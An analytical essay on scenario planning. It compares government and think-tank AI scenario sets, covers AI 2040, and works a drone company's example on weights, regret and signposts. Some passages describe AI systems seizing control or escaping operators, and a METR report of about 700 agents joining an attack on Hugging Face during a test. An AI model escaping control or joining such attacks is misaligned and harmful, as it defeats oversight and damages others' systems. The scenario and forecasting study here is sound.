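These pairs show that capability alone doesn't determine what happens, but readers can't tell which other factor matters most, because the scores within each pair differ on all five remaining axes. Cooperation, for instance, is 5 in Augmented Growth and 1 in Transformation Economy, but readers can't tell how many jobs that difference saves. The energy outlooks that change one factor at a time are better suited to this kind of question.

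Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, but for different reasons. In Slow Burn, limits in chips, data and model design slow progress. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips. A department watching for a slowdown would need to follow research results to spot the first and East Asian politics to spot the second.

### Assuming that capable AI will be used

The Government Office for Science says its scenarios generally assume that higher capability leads to higher adoption, because more reliable systems are useful for more tasks and earn more trust. It also says adoption could lag behind capability if companies restrict access to their best systems, or if laws, habits and slow organisations delay their use. Fewer people would then lose their jobs.

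No scenario covers that possibility, because every world with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. If applied strictly to the extremes, the assumption would remove the 16 of 64 combinations that pair high capability with low adoption.

The 2023 set did contain such a future, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. It also scored 5 for access, because anyone could run its very capable models. When the office merged this scenario into Take-Off, the low use and open access both disappeared, and the set no longer has a world in which the most capable AI is freely available.

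The gap matters because present conditions are close to it. According to evidence in the revision, only about one in four British firms uses AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms do. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains in America "debatable and not large". Consumers have adopted AI much faster, but business use looks closer to an adoption score of 1 than to a 4.

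People who use the set can overlook the case it leaves out. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off as its starting points. None of the three describes a health service that has access to excellent AI but barely uses it.

### Five scenarios with two endings each

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its set of AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) arranges five scenarios by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. Each scenario splits into two endings.

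| Scenario | Main story | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Data and money run short, and progress stalls | AI becomes cheap, local and trusted | Freely available agents set off a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | European and open alternatives survive | The companies use their power against governments |
| Diplomacy | Alarming incidents push governments to cooperate | Licences make AI safe but favour a few firms | Trust breaks down and rivalry returns |
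| Arms Race | America and China compete for a military advantage | War | An uneasy truce between three blocs |
| Take-off | AI automates its own development | Abundance, with machines doing most of the governing | AI systems seize control |

The endings share a history up to a particular event. In Plateau, an invented company, FrontierAI, bets on one enormous training run in 2027. If the result disappoints, investors pull out and AI becomes an ordinary part of life. If it succeeds, rivals copy the method, one of them publishes its model, and hackers remove the safeguards. The fork shows readers what to watch for, which the British scores don't. But the label "Plateau" is misleading, because the second ending begins with a breakthrough.

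The two axes are mainly a way to display the set, and Özcan and colleagues say they are not precisely defined. The Centre for Future Generations started from 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. Each is a yes-or-no question, usually with a number attached. For example, one question is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, and another is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The nine questions give 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded many combinations by looking at pairs and triplets of answers, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these using comments from 20 outside experts.

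Unlike the British office, the centre explains several of its strikes, so an outsider can challenge them. One strike removes futures in which a single developer leads everyone by at least a year, the American lead over China is under a year, and no international agreement exists. The centre assumes that the first two conditions can't both hold without an agreement, but they can if the leading developer is Chinese. The strike therefore removes futures with a clear Chinese lead and no agreement, which is surprising in a set so concerned with rivalry between the two countries.

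The centre also left out scenarios in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered these scenarios incoherent or unlikely. Ruling out one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations. Someone who reads only the finished stories could easily mistake the link between open models and large-scale misuse for a finding.

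The centre also treats job losses and the number of AI users as consequences of other factors, so neither is among the nine questions. The British office gives each its own axis, which in principle makes it easier to describe capable AI that few people use. But the office gave up this advantage by assuming that adoption follows capability.

The stories in a scenario set don't always match the numbers. The Take-off scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* assumes that the computing power used for training grows more than fivefold a year. On the centre's method page, growth in the same scenario starts at 3.5 times a year and then slows. Over four years, fivefold growth would multiply computing power by 625, compared with about 150 for growth of 3.5 times a year, even without the slowdown. The two figures may measure different things, but a reader comparing the story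 with the chart can't tell.

### One detailed story

The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes single scenarios in far greater detail. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland were among the centre's 20 experts, and the centre used the group's estimates of computing power as an upper limit. Similar plots in the two groups' scenarios are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the groups had worked independently.

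The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in 2025 as a forecast. *AI 2040*, the group's July 2026 announcement, summarises the earlier prediction that the race to build AI smarter than people would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* is a recommendation: "It's what we think *should* happen" (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026).

In the scenario, America and China agree in 2029 not to race. AI companies make their research public, dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and the world reaches superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is normative, but the effects it describes are meant as predictions of what would happen if governments adopted the plan. Critics who think the deal is unlikely can therefore still ask whether it would work.

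The authors defend the detail with a test they call "scenario scrutiny". They say anyone proposing a policy should try to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. Writers often find that the policy is less likely to work than it seemed, or that it has unpleasant side effects. A score from 1 to 5 can't reveal these problems, because someone can assign it without deciding who acts first or what happens next.

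Detail also gives readers something to check. One reader noticed a footnote in which world output grows by "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. This presumably means 200 times, which would still require growth of about 70 per cent a year for a decade. In the British outlook for Augmented Growth, the economy expands by up to a third over the same decade, or about 3 per cent a year. The two sources differ far more on growth than their general tone suggests.

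This approach covers a narrower range of futures. The authors contrast their plan with four others, but these are different ways for America to respond. The main story can still follow only one timetable and one set of reactions from the rest of the world. One reader, Csaba Tóth, objected in a comment on the announcement that the story assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. He also pointed out the lack of a future in which the American government takes over the AI companies. A set with several scenarios could have covered that possibility in a separate story.

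Séb Krier made a related complaint, that this way of preparing "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes this complaint and replies that the exact opposite is true and that he misrepresents the proposal. The reply has a point on the substance, since a plan that slows development and makes research public does leave time to notice mistakes. Krier's worry applies better to how people read such a plan. After many pages about one sequence of events, readers can easily forget which steps the plan needs and which were chosen to keep the story moving.

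They call the criticisms by Tom Davidson, Richard Ngo and the blogger 1a3orn constructive. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* separates objections that attempting the plan would fail to achieve its authors' goals from objections that it would destroy things the reviewer values. Scrutinizing a scenario can help with the first kind but can't settle the second, because two people may agree on every event in a story and still disagree about whether they want it to happen.

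In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the unlikely events in the story by arguing that a scenario without any would be even less likely. He is right that some unlikely events will probably happen, but that is no reason to expect these particular ones.

The group's reputation rests partly on Kokotajlo's record. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits him with "eerie accuracy" for the years 2021 to 2025. This record is a reason to take *AI 2027* seriously, but, as with Shell's success in 1973, few people revisit the scenarios that turned out wrong.

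### How the scenarios have aged

In 2023 the most cautious British scenario was called AI Disappoints. By 2026 it had become Slow Burn, because the office no longer thought AI was likely to conclusively disappoint. Even if the models stopped improving quickly, companies could still find new uses for the ones they had.

The office also had to raise the bottom of its capability scale. The lowest outcome for 2030 in the first set, "call and response" under supervision, was out of date within about two years. The revision cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and measures the length of software tasks by how long they take people. The length of task that the best models complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. In the new set, AI with a capability score of 1 already outperforms experts in software engineering.

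The scores from the two editions therefore can't be compared directly. People use AI more in Slow Burn than in AI Disappoints, but the adoption score falls from 2 to 1 because a 1 now stands for widespread use.

Parts of the new scale were out of date within six months. At its lowest level, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading developer, has already reached that point. AI at that level also can't drive scientific breakthroughs on its own, but in October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

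The cautious description still fits fields where a computer can't check the answer. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Much like the AI in Slow Burn, they tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the important findings.

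In Open Frontier, AI systems occasionally escape their operators' control and coordinate large numbers of copies by 2030. This also happened earlier than in the scenario. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026. The scenario links this danger mainly to freely available models, but OpenAI was testing these agents internally.

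The Centre for Future Generations dated the events in its scenarios, which makes them easier to check. Plateau has fared worst. It has investment drying up and progress flattening by late 2026, but Furman describes data centre construction as part of one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That estimate is closer to Take-off, in which AI agents triple the pace of research during 2027.

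The Big AI scenario has been partly accurate so far. Its capable agents that still need human oversight resemble current ones, but it puts Chinese companies more than a year behind American ones by early 2027. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights trails the best public American models by about three months. New American limits on Chinese access to chips could still widen the gap. In the Diplomacy scenario, a safety scare in 2026 leads to a pause in AI development. Such a scare has occurred, but development has not paused.

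At most one of the five scenarios could have come true in full, so Plateau's wrong dates don't discredit the set. But anyone who uses the set now needs a new cautious case, in which progress slows from the level of late 2026 rather than 2025.

*AI 2040* also has a problem with dates. In the future it recommends, governments reach a deal in 2029. Four months after publishing it, the AI Futures Project's forecasters wrote in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down. They had said they were unsure how much time remained and had picked a timetable because a story needs one. A wrong date does less harm to a recommendation than to a forecast, but this recommendation works only if governments reach the deal before the companies reach superintelligence.

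## Using scenarios in forecasts and decisions

The drone company's board must now use its scenarios to decide how large a network to build. For that it needs conditional forecasts, which predict an outcome assuming that a given scenario or event holds. A formula gave 29.7, 106.1 and 326.3 for the non-supportive, baseline and supportive cases, where each point is 100,000 parcels open to drones in 2046. Because they came from a formula, these figures began as projections. They become conditional forecasts once the planners are willing to say, "If the market is weak and the rules stay strict, we expect about 3 million parcels."

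The board may also want a single figure. If the planners give the three cases chances of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, the weighted average is:

0.30 × 29.7 + 0.50 × 106.1 + 0.20 × 326.3 = 127.2

That is 12.7 million parcels, a fifth more than in the baseline. The average is higher even though the planners consider the non-supportive case more likely than the supportive one, because the supportive case is 220 points above the baseline and the non-supportive case is only 76 below it. A company that looks only at its baseline will therefore underestimate its average result. But the board should expect a result below the average, because two of the three cases, with a combined chance of 80 per cent, fall short of it.

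### Giving weights to ranges, not stories

Strictly speaking, the planners can't give the baseline a 50 per cent chance as written, because it has the market growing by 5 per cent every year and the authority opening exactly 40 per cent of the routes. The chance of precisely that future is close to zero. *The Scenario Culture* (Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about electricity prices. An energy scenario usually sets a price for every year, and the real price will almost certainly follow a different path, so a probability for the scenario's path means very little.

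Adding detail to a scenario makes it even less likely, as with the family's high-rate mortgage scenario, but readers can easily forget this. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, warn that someone might think a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, although the second includes the first.

Planners therefore have to assign weights to ranges of futures that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility. The drone planners use three ranges: fewer than 6 million parcels, 6 to 20 million, and more than 20 million. They give the middle range a 50 per cent chance, compared with the one in four they had given their exact combination of baseline levels, because other combinations also lead to that range. Using each scenario to represent its whole range is a further assumption. If a typical result in the top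 range were 250 points instead of 326.3, the weighted average would fall from 127 to 112.

Published scenario sets seldom cover every possibility. Scoblic (2021), in *Managing Geopolitical Risks Through Strategic Foresight*, tells executives that scenarios are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025), in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, found that a set from the consultancy Oxford Economics had no scenario combining low economic growth with low temperatures, or high growth with high temperatures. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest giving some probability to "something else" when a set has gaps like these. Planners cannot forecast parcels for a future that hasn't been described, but the board should know whether they gave "something else" a probability of 5 per cent or 30 per cent.

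### What economists expect from AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey about the American economy, illustrates the whole procedure. It describes three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The researchers asked 69 economists, along with AI specialists, skilled forecasters and members of the public, which scenario would best match the world in 2030. One of the three must be the best match, so the answers cover every possible future even if none of the scenarios comes true.

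They then asked for forecasts of the economy in each scenario. The table gives the economists' forecasts for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. That share was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025. The participation figures are from the paper, as reported in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

| AI progress by 2030 | Average chance | Median forecast of participation in 2050 |
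|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 55.0% |

The weighted average is 57.6 per cent. When the economists forecast participation directly, without assuming a scenario, their median was 58.3 per cent. Medians across a group need not add up the way one person's expectations should, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Karger and colleagues checked each person's forecasts for contradictions and invited corrections, which changed the overall results little.

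Forecasts also stay useful for longer when they are kept separate from the weights. The economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026. A reader who now thinks rapid progress is much more likely than they did can keep the economists' conditional forecasts and change only the weights. With weights of 10, 40 and 50 per cent, the average falls to 56.2 per cent.

The difference between two conditional forecasts can reflect more than the effect of the condition. Participation is 4.2 points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, which Karger and colleagues convert into roughly 10 million jobs lost to AI. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress probably differs from a slow one in other ways too. The same problem affects the drone company's forecasts. Its authority is more likely to open the suburbs if drones have flown safely for years, and a good safety record would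 also attract customers. A forecast of high demand "if the suburbs open" therefore includes some demand that opening the suburbs wouldn't create.

Knowing which scenario will come true may also remove less uncertainty than people hope. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that differences between scenarios account for only 5.2 per cent of the variance in forecasts. Most of the disagreement is about what very capable AI would do to the economy. In the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, with an 80 per cent range from 1 to 7 per cent. A conditional forecast that gave only the median would hide most of the uncertainty.

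### The dispute over probabilities

Planners in Shell's tradition, like Kahn before them, generally refuse to put probabilities on scenarios. They can justify this with the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. With risk, people know how often each outcome occurs, either from calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. With uncertainty, they don't. Scenarios for 2046 fall under uncertainty because there are no comparable past cases to count.

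The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) took the same position and gave none of its 40 scenarios a probability. It justifies using alternative scenarios by citing poor scientific understanding, missing data and the inherent uncertainty of future events. Wheatcroft and colleagues add that, because governments set up the IPCC and read its work, an alarming scenario may prompt them to act and thereby become less likely. According to van Vuuren (2008), a storyline also keeps the complicated parts of a scenario consistent and makes modellers think more creatively about what could happen.

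The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that readers would assign probabilities anyway, and that theirs would be worse than the experts'. Prinn and Webster (2007) called the lack of an explicit probabilistic design a major shortcoming of the 2000 scenarios. Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that detailed storylines add to the problem, because a vivid future seems more likely than it is and makes others harder to imagine. Schweizer, who later tested the panel's storylines for coherence, cites Morgan and Keith's paper on overconfidence, the tendency to neglect extreme outcomes.

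Rebonato and colleagues argue that investors need probabilities for climate scenarios, because the price of an asset depends on its expected income, which nobody can calculate without probabilities. Users of ordinary financial scenarios can at least compare them with decades of market history, but no such history exists for a much warmer world.

They propose two ways to get the missing numbers. In one, they start from 5,905 published estimates of the best carbon tax and shift the whole distribution down until its average matches what governments charge. In the other, they ignore those estimates and assume little beyond the actual price and a ceiling on what the world would pay. Both give similar results, with median warming of about 2.75 degrees by 2100 and a 35 to 40 per cent chance of more than 3 degrees.

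That agreement offers only limited reassurance, because both methods use the same average carbon price and the same model of the climate and economy. If governments turn out to be much stricter or laxer than today's prices suggest, both answers will be wrong in the same direction. Still, anyone can identify and challenge that assumption, which they can't do with the assumptions behind a probability that a reader made up in private.

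People still attach probabilities to scenarios that are published without them. In 2014 a manager at National Grid, the company that ran Britain's electricity network, said it applied no probabilities to its scenarios: "We like to believe each scenario is equally plausible." Wheatcroft and colleagues point out that giving no probabilities could itself suggest that no scenario is likelier than another. Schneider's side has the stronger argument here. Those who refuse to give probabilities are right that a precise number for a detailed story is meaningless, but that is a reason to put rough weights on ranges and check how much the decision depends on those weights.

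### Choosing a capacity with and without weights

Many scenario sets are never used in a decision. Parson (2008) found in *Useful global-change scenarios* that scenarios had been only weakly and indirectly connected to decisions in debates on global change. The drone company has an easier task because its scenarios have one user and serve one decision.

Suppose each unit of capacity costs 1, whether or not the company uses it, and each unit served earns 2. The available sites allow a capacity of 50, 150 or 300 units, and no rival takes any of the parcels. If the company builds 150 units and the non-supportive case occurs, it serves 29.7 units and earns 59.4, which leaves a loss of 90.6 after the cost of 150.

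| Capacity | Profit, non-supportive (30%) | Profit, baseline (50%) | Profit, supportive (20%) | Expected profit | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.4 | 50 | 50 | 37.8 | 250 |
| 150 | −90.6 | 62.2 | 150 | 33.9 | 150 |
| 300 | −240.6 | −87.8 | 300 | −56.1 | 250 |

Expected profit is the average of the three profits, weighted by the probability of each scenario. It is highest for a capacity of 50. Regret is the gap between a choice's profit and the best profit available in the same scenario. If the company builds a capacity of 50 and the supportive case happens, it makes a profit of 50 when it could have made 300, so its regret is 250. A board that wants to minimize its largest possible regret builds a capacity of 150.

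The expected-profit rule assumes that the weights are about right. Here they would have to be implausibly accurate, because moving just 2 percentage points from the non-supportive case to the supportive one would give a capacity of 150 the highest expected profit. So would weighting all three cases equally, as a board might do if told they were "equally plausible". The rule also assumes that losing 90.6 hurts only as much as gaining 90.6 helps, which isn't true for a company that the loss would bankrupt.

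The weights are more useful for judging the largest network. A capacity of 300 beats 150 only if the supportive case has a better than even chance. Nobody at the company believes it does, so the board can reject 300 without agreeing on exact probabilities. Planners who distrust probabilities can work backwards like this in any decision by asking what someone would have to believe to prefer each option.

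The regret rule needs no weights, which National Grid gave as an advantage when it used the rule in 2015. National Grid said the cases should cover a range of credible outcomes. Wheatcroft and colleagues reply that anyone who leaves out a scenario as too unlikely has already made a judgement about probability. In the drone example, that judgement decides the result. If the board leaves out the supportive case, the worst regret falls to 12.2 for a capacity of 50 but is still 100 for a capacity of 150, so the board would build 50.

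The result also depends on which options are on the list. If the company loses the site for the largest network, which the board was never going to build, the best possible profit in the supportive case drops to 150. The worst regret is then 100 for both remaining sizes, so the rule no longer favors either.

Defenders of the rule say that people and organisations dread missing an opportunity. Wheatcroft and colleagues consider this a weak justification, because it builds the decision maker's biases into the method. The rule is easier to defend under deep uncertainty, when the people involved can't agree on any probabilities. Even then, it seems wiser to compare several rules than to rely on one. For example, a board that wants the best worst-case profit would build 50, the only size that makes money in all three cases.

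Planners can also go wrong by designing options only for the baseline. Scenario discovery shows where a plan fails, but planners still have to design a better one. In *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, Eker and Kwakkel (2018) used a simple model of a town that decides each year how much pollution to release into a lake. Searching under several contrasting scenarios produced policies that held up better across many futures than those found under the reference scenario alone, as well as a wider variety of trade-offs. The drone company might similarly find a network that it can build in stages, which it would have no reason to look for if the baseline were certain.

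### Turning scenarios into questions

Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a way to learn early which future is becoming more likely. They argued that scenarios are too broad to act on and forecasts are too narrow. Even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, so asking them about 2046 is pointless. They can, however, answer short-term questions that are relevant to 2046.

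Each question has to pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, while "Will I fall in love?" is too vague. Planners then build a cluster of several questions for each scenario. Different kinds of questions are better than several versions of one, because a single misleading event then has less effect.

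Their example uses four scenarios for China in 2050, taken from a RAND report. For "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and when its state broadcaster would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. If the forecasts for all the questions moved in the same direction, the American government might reconsider its strategy before any of the events had happened.

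Neither of the first two events occurred. Taiwan kept the island, and China's economy grew by about 5 per cent in 2023. These answers reveal little about 2050, because few people had expected anything else. Planners who use the proposal still have to find questions whose answers would change their minds.

The drone planners can measure how much the answer to a question would change their forecast. They consider asking, "Will the aviation authority publish a draft rule by 31 December 2027 that opens at least 60 per cent of our planned routes?" They give this a 30 per cent chance. If it happens, they would raise the chance of the supportive range from 20 to 40 per cent. If it doesn't, they must lower it to 11.4 per cent, because the two figures, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20. On average, the answer would move their forecast up or down by 12 percentage points.

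The planners would learn about thirty times as much from the draft rule as from a question about a national ban on delivery drones. A ban would reduce the supportive chance to zero, but the planners think a ban by that date has only a 1 per cent chance, so the expected change is 0.4 points.

The answer on the draft rule would also change what the company builds. Suppose the chances of the non-supportive and baseline cases stay in a ratio of 3 to 5. After a yes, a capacity of 150 has an expected profit of 62.9, against 40.9 for a capacity of 50. After a no, a capacity of 50 is better, with an expected profit of 36.5 against 21.5 for 150. If the board waits for the answer, its expected profit is 44.4, compared with 37.8 if it builds 50 now. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay costs less than 6.6.

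### Testing the questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea to find early indicators of a very distant outcome, human extinction caused by AI before 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists and three skilled forecasters. Each person estimated the risk of extinction, then named events that would change the estimate and said by how much. The events form a tree in which the probability of each event depends on what happened before it.

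The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. For example, they turned a vague worry about AI taking power from people partly into the question of whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would freeze assets affecting at least 1 per cent of its population for more than a year. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of the final outcome.

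Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because people on those websites choose questions for many reasons and most have no special interest in extinction. The estimates also came from only eight forecasters, who spent a minute or less on some of them. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, would on average resolve only about 6 per cent of a forecaster's uncertainty, compared with 0.3 per cent for the best website question.

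The process took more than 20 interviews, which is more than most planners can manage. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a broader routine from RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus. Planners break each scenario into its driving forces, list the signals that would show each force at work, and turn the most informative signals into forecasting questions. As the forecasts change, the planners revise the scenarios and brief decision makers in time for their regular planning rounds.

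### Choosing signposts and thresholds

A signpost is an observable event or number that planners choose in advance to show which scenario the world is moving towards. The practice is older than forecasting tournaments. In the early 1960s American intelligence analysts listed actions, such as large troop movements, that might come before an attack by the Soviet Union and its allies.

People watching for signs of a scenario they have imagined tend to see evidence for it everywhere, and they are poor at telling which events matter. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an analysis of nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of what they were reporting. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports that no journalist wrote about the 2012 paper on the gene-editing technique CRISPR when it came out.

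It helps to choose signposts that could count against the favoured scenario and to write down in advance what would follow from each. The drone planners choose four signposts.

| Question | Why it is informative | What the company does if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Will the authority publish a draft rule by 31 December 2027 that opens at least 60% of planned routes? | A draft is far more likely before permissive rules than before strict ones | Raises the supportive chance to 40% and considers a capacity of 150 |
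| Will growth in small parcels average less than 3% a year from 2027 to 2029? | Growth this low would be unusual in the baseline | Raises the non-supportive chance and postpones further depots |
| Will another operator apply to build a depot in the region by 31 December 2028? | None of the three main cases includes a rival | Recalculates every profit with half the parcels |
| Will a delivery drone kill someone in the country before 2030? | A death would count against permissive rules | Reruns the supportive case with rules that tighten |

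They reject the share of routes open in 2028, which seems an obvious candidate, because all their scenarios keep the 2026 rules until 2030 and so would give the same figure.

The threshold for parcel growth uses a three-year average because single years are noisy. Suppose the underlying growth rate is 5 per cent, but the yearly figure typically strays from it by 3 points in either direction. If the swings follow a bell curve, yearly growth falls below 3 per cent about one year in four, even though the underlying rate hasn't changed. A three-year average falls below it only about 12 per cent of the time. The average also gives a later warning, so a company that could cancel a depot cheaply might prefer the single-year figure and accept more false alarms.

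Thresholds for AI are harder to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends concrete triggers and gives two examples: governments should revise scenarios in which powerful AI arrives late if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks by themselves, or if they substantially automate more than 50 per cent of AI research. The second trigger fails the clairvoyance test until someone specifies how to measure the percentage. Anthropic is already well past 50 per cent if the measure is the share of code written by AI, but the figure could be quite different for the share of decisions about which experiments to run.

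### Tracking the signposts and revising the set

The AI indicators from the interviews now serve as publicly tracked signposts. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened on 12 August 2024 and is due to run until 2100. Anyone can forecast the final question about extinction and four of the most informative nearer-term indicators. Each indicator also has a conditional pair, in which people forecast the final outcome once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't.

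An organisation that follows the series can watch each indicator for a rising forecast of the event, which gives a warning before the event occurs. It can also watch for a shrinking gap between the two conditional forecasts, which shows that people no longer consider the event a useful sign and that it is time to find another. Nobody can check yet whether the indicators work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up when questions begin to resolve in 2030, to see whether forecasters change their views by as much as they said they would. The final question may be impossible to score, because few people would be left to score it if the answer were yes.

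When a signpost provides evidence about which scenario is unfolding, planners often need to change only the weights they give the scenarios. If the authority publishes its draft rule, the drone company's three cases still describe possible futures, so the planners can keep them. They need a new scenario when events fall outside the range the set covers. Parcel growth of 10 per cent a year for three years would require one, because the highest growth rate in the set is 8 per cent. They also have to rebuild the set when its starting point is out of date. For example, cases that start from the 2026 flight rules will need replacing once new rules take effect in 2030.

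Some changes don't trigger any signpost, so planners also need a fixed review date. The drone planners review their set every autumn before the board sets its budget. They also review it immediately if a drone kills someone or a rival applies for a depot. They keep each old version with its weights, so in 2030 the board can see what the planners believed in 2026 and which signposts gave warning.

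## What the evidence says about scenario planning

People who recommend scenario planning claim that it improves forecasts, leads to better judgement and decisions, and helps organisations get better results. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others. For example, the drone company's board could forecast parcel numbers badly and still choose a sensible number of depots. It could also choose sensibly but lose money because a rival arrived.

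There is little evidence for using fixed outside factors, baselines or contrasting cases. By 1981, 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies reported using scenarios, but Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three experiments on whether scenarios change managers' judgement, all with students. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, still describe experiments in futures and foresight as extremely rare. Shell's experience in 1973 doesn't make up for the lack of experiments, because there is nothing to compare it with.

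### Do scenarios make people less sure?

People tend to be too sure of their estimates. When they give ranges that they are 90 per cent sure contain the true figure, far fewer than 90 per cent of the ranges usually do. Supporters of scenario planning hope that it widens these ranges by reminding people how differently things could turn out.

Two studies reached opposite results on whether scenarios make people less confident in their estimates. In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Schoemaker had MBA students estimate figures such as a company's profit margin or market share, with a range around each estimate, then work through scenarios and answer again. Their ranges became wider. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast such things as world population and the murder rate in Chicago over five decades. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident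 in their forecasts than a control group.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the studies' designs may explain the conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges just because they were considering the same question a second time. His students had also chosen issues they knew something about, while few undergraduates know much about murder rates.

Two other experiments support Kuhn and Sniezek's finding. Schnaars and Topol (1987) gave people past sales figures along with an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario. The scenarios made people more confident in their sales forecasts but no more accurate. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) also found that scenarios raised confidence when people gave their forecasts as ranges.

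Phadnis and colleagues studied professionals instead of students, in one-day workshops at American transport agencies. Shippers, carriers and government planners judged real investments, such as highways and rail lines, over a 30-year horizon. Each expert answered a questionnaire a few days before the workshop, spent the morning on one scenario and the afternoon on all of them, and then answered the same questions again. At an ocean port, about 70 per cent of 285 judgements changed in some way, but average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. At a state transport department, 55 per cent of 343 judgements changed, again with no clear overall shift in confidence.

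These experiments measured different kinds of confidence. Someone can easily give a narrow range for a market-share estimate without being certain that a port should build a rail line, or the reverse. Wider ranges aren't always better. A board can do nothing with a forecast that the parcel market in 2046 will be between zero and a billion, even though that forecast is very unlikely to be wrong.

### Why detailed stories mislead

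Two psychological effects help explain how scenarios change estimates. One is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it, as in the example of a war over the Taiwan Strait. The other, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973, is the tendency to use the ease of imagining a scenario as a clue to how likely the event is.

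The other effect is that people can give a possibility a higher total probability when they split it into parts. The drone planners gave the range above 20 million parcels a 20 per cent chance. If they had asked separately about reaching it through a driver shortage, through a contract with a large shop and through some other route, they might have got 12, 10 and 8 per cent, or 30 in total. If they had split the other ranges as well, the whole set could easily have added up to 130 per cent. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that scenario exercises led some experts to give probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.

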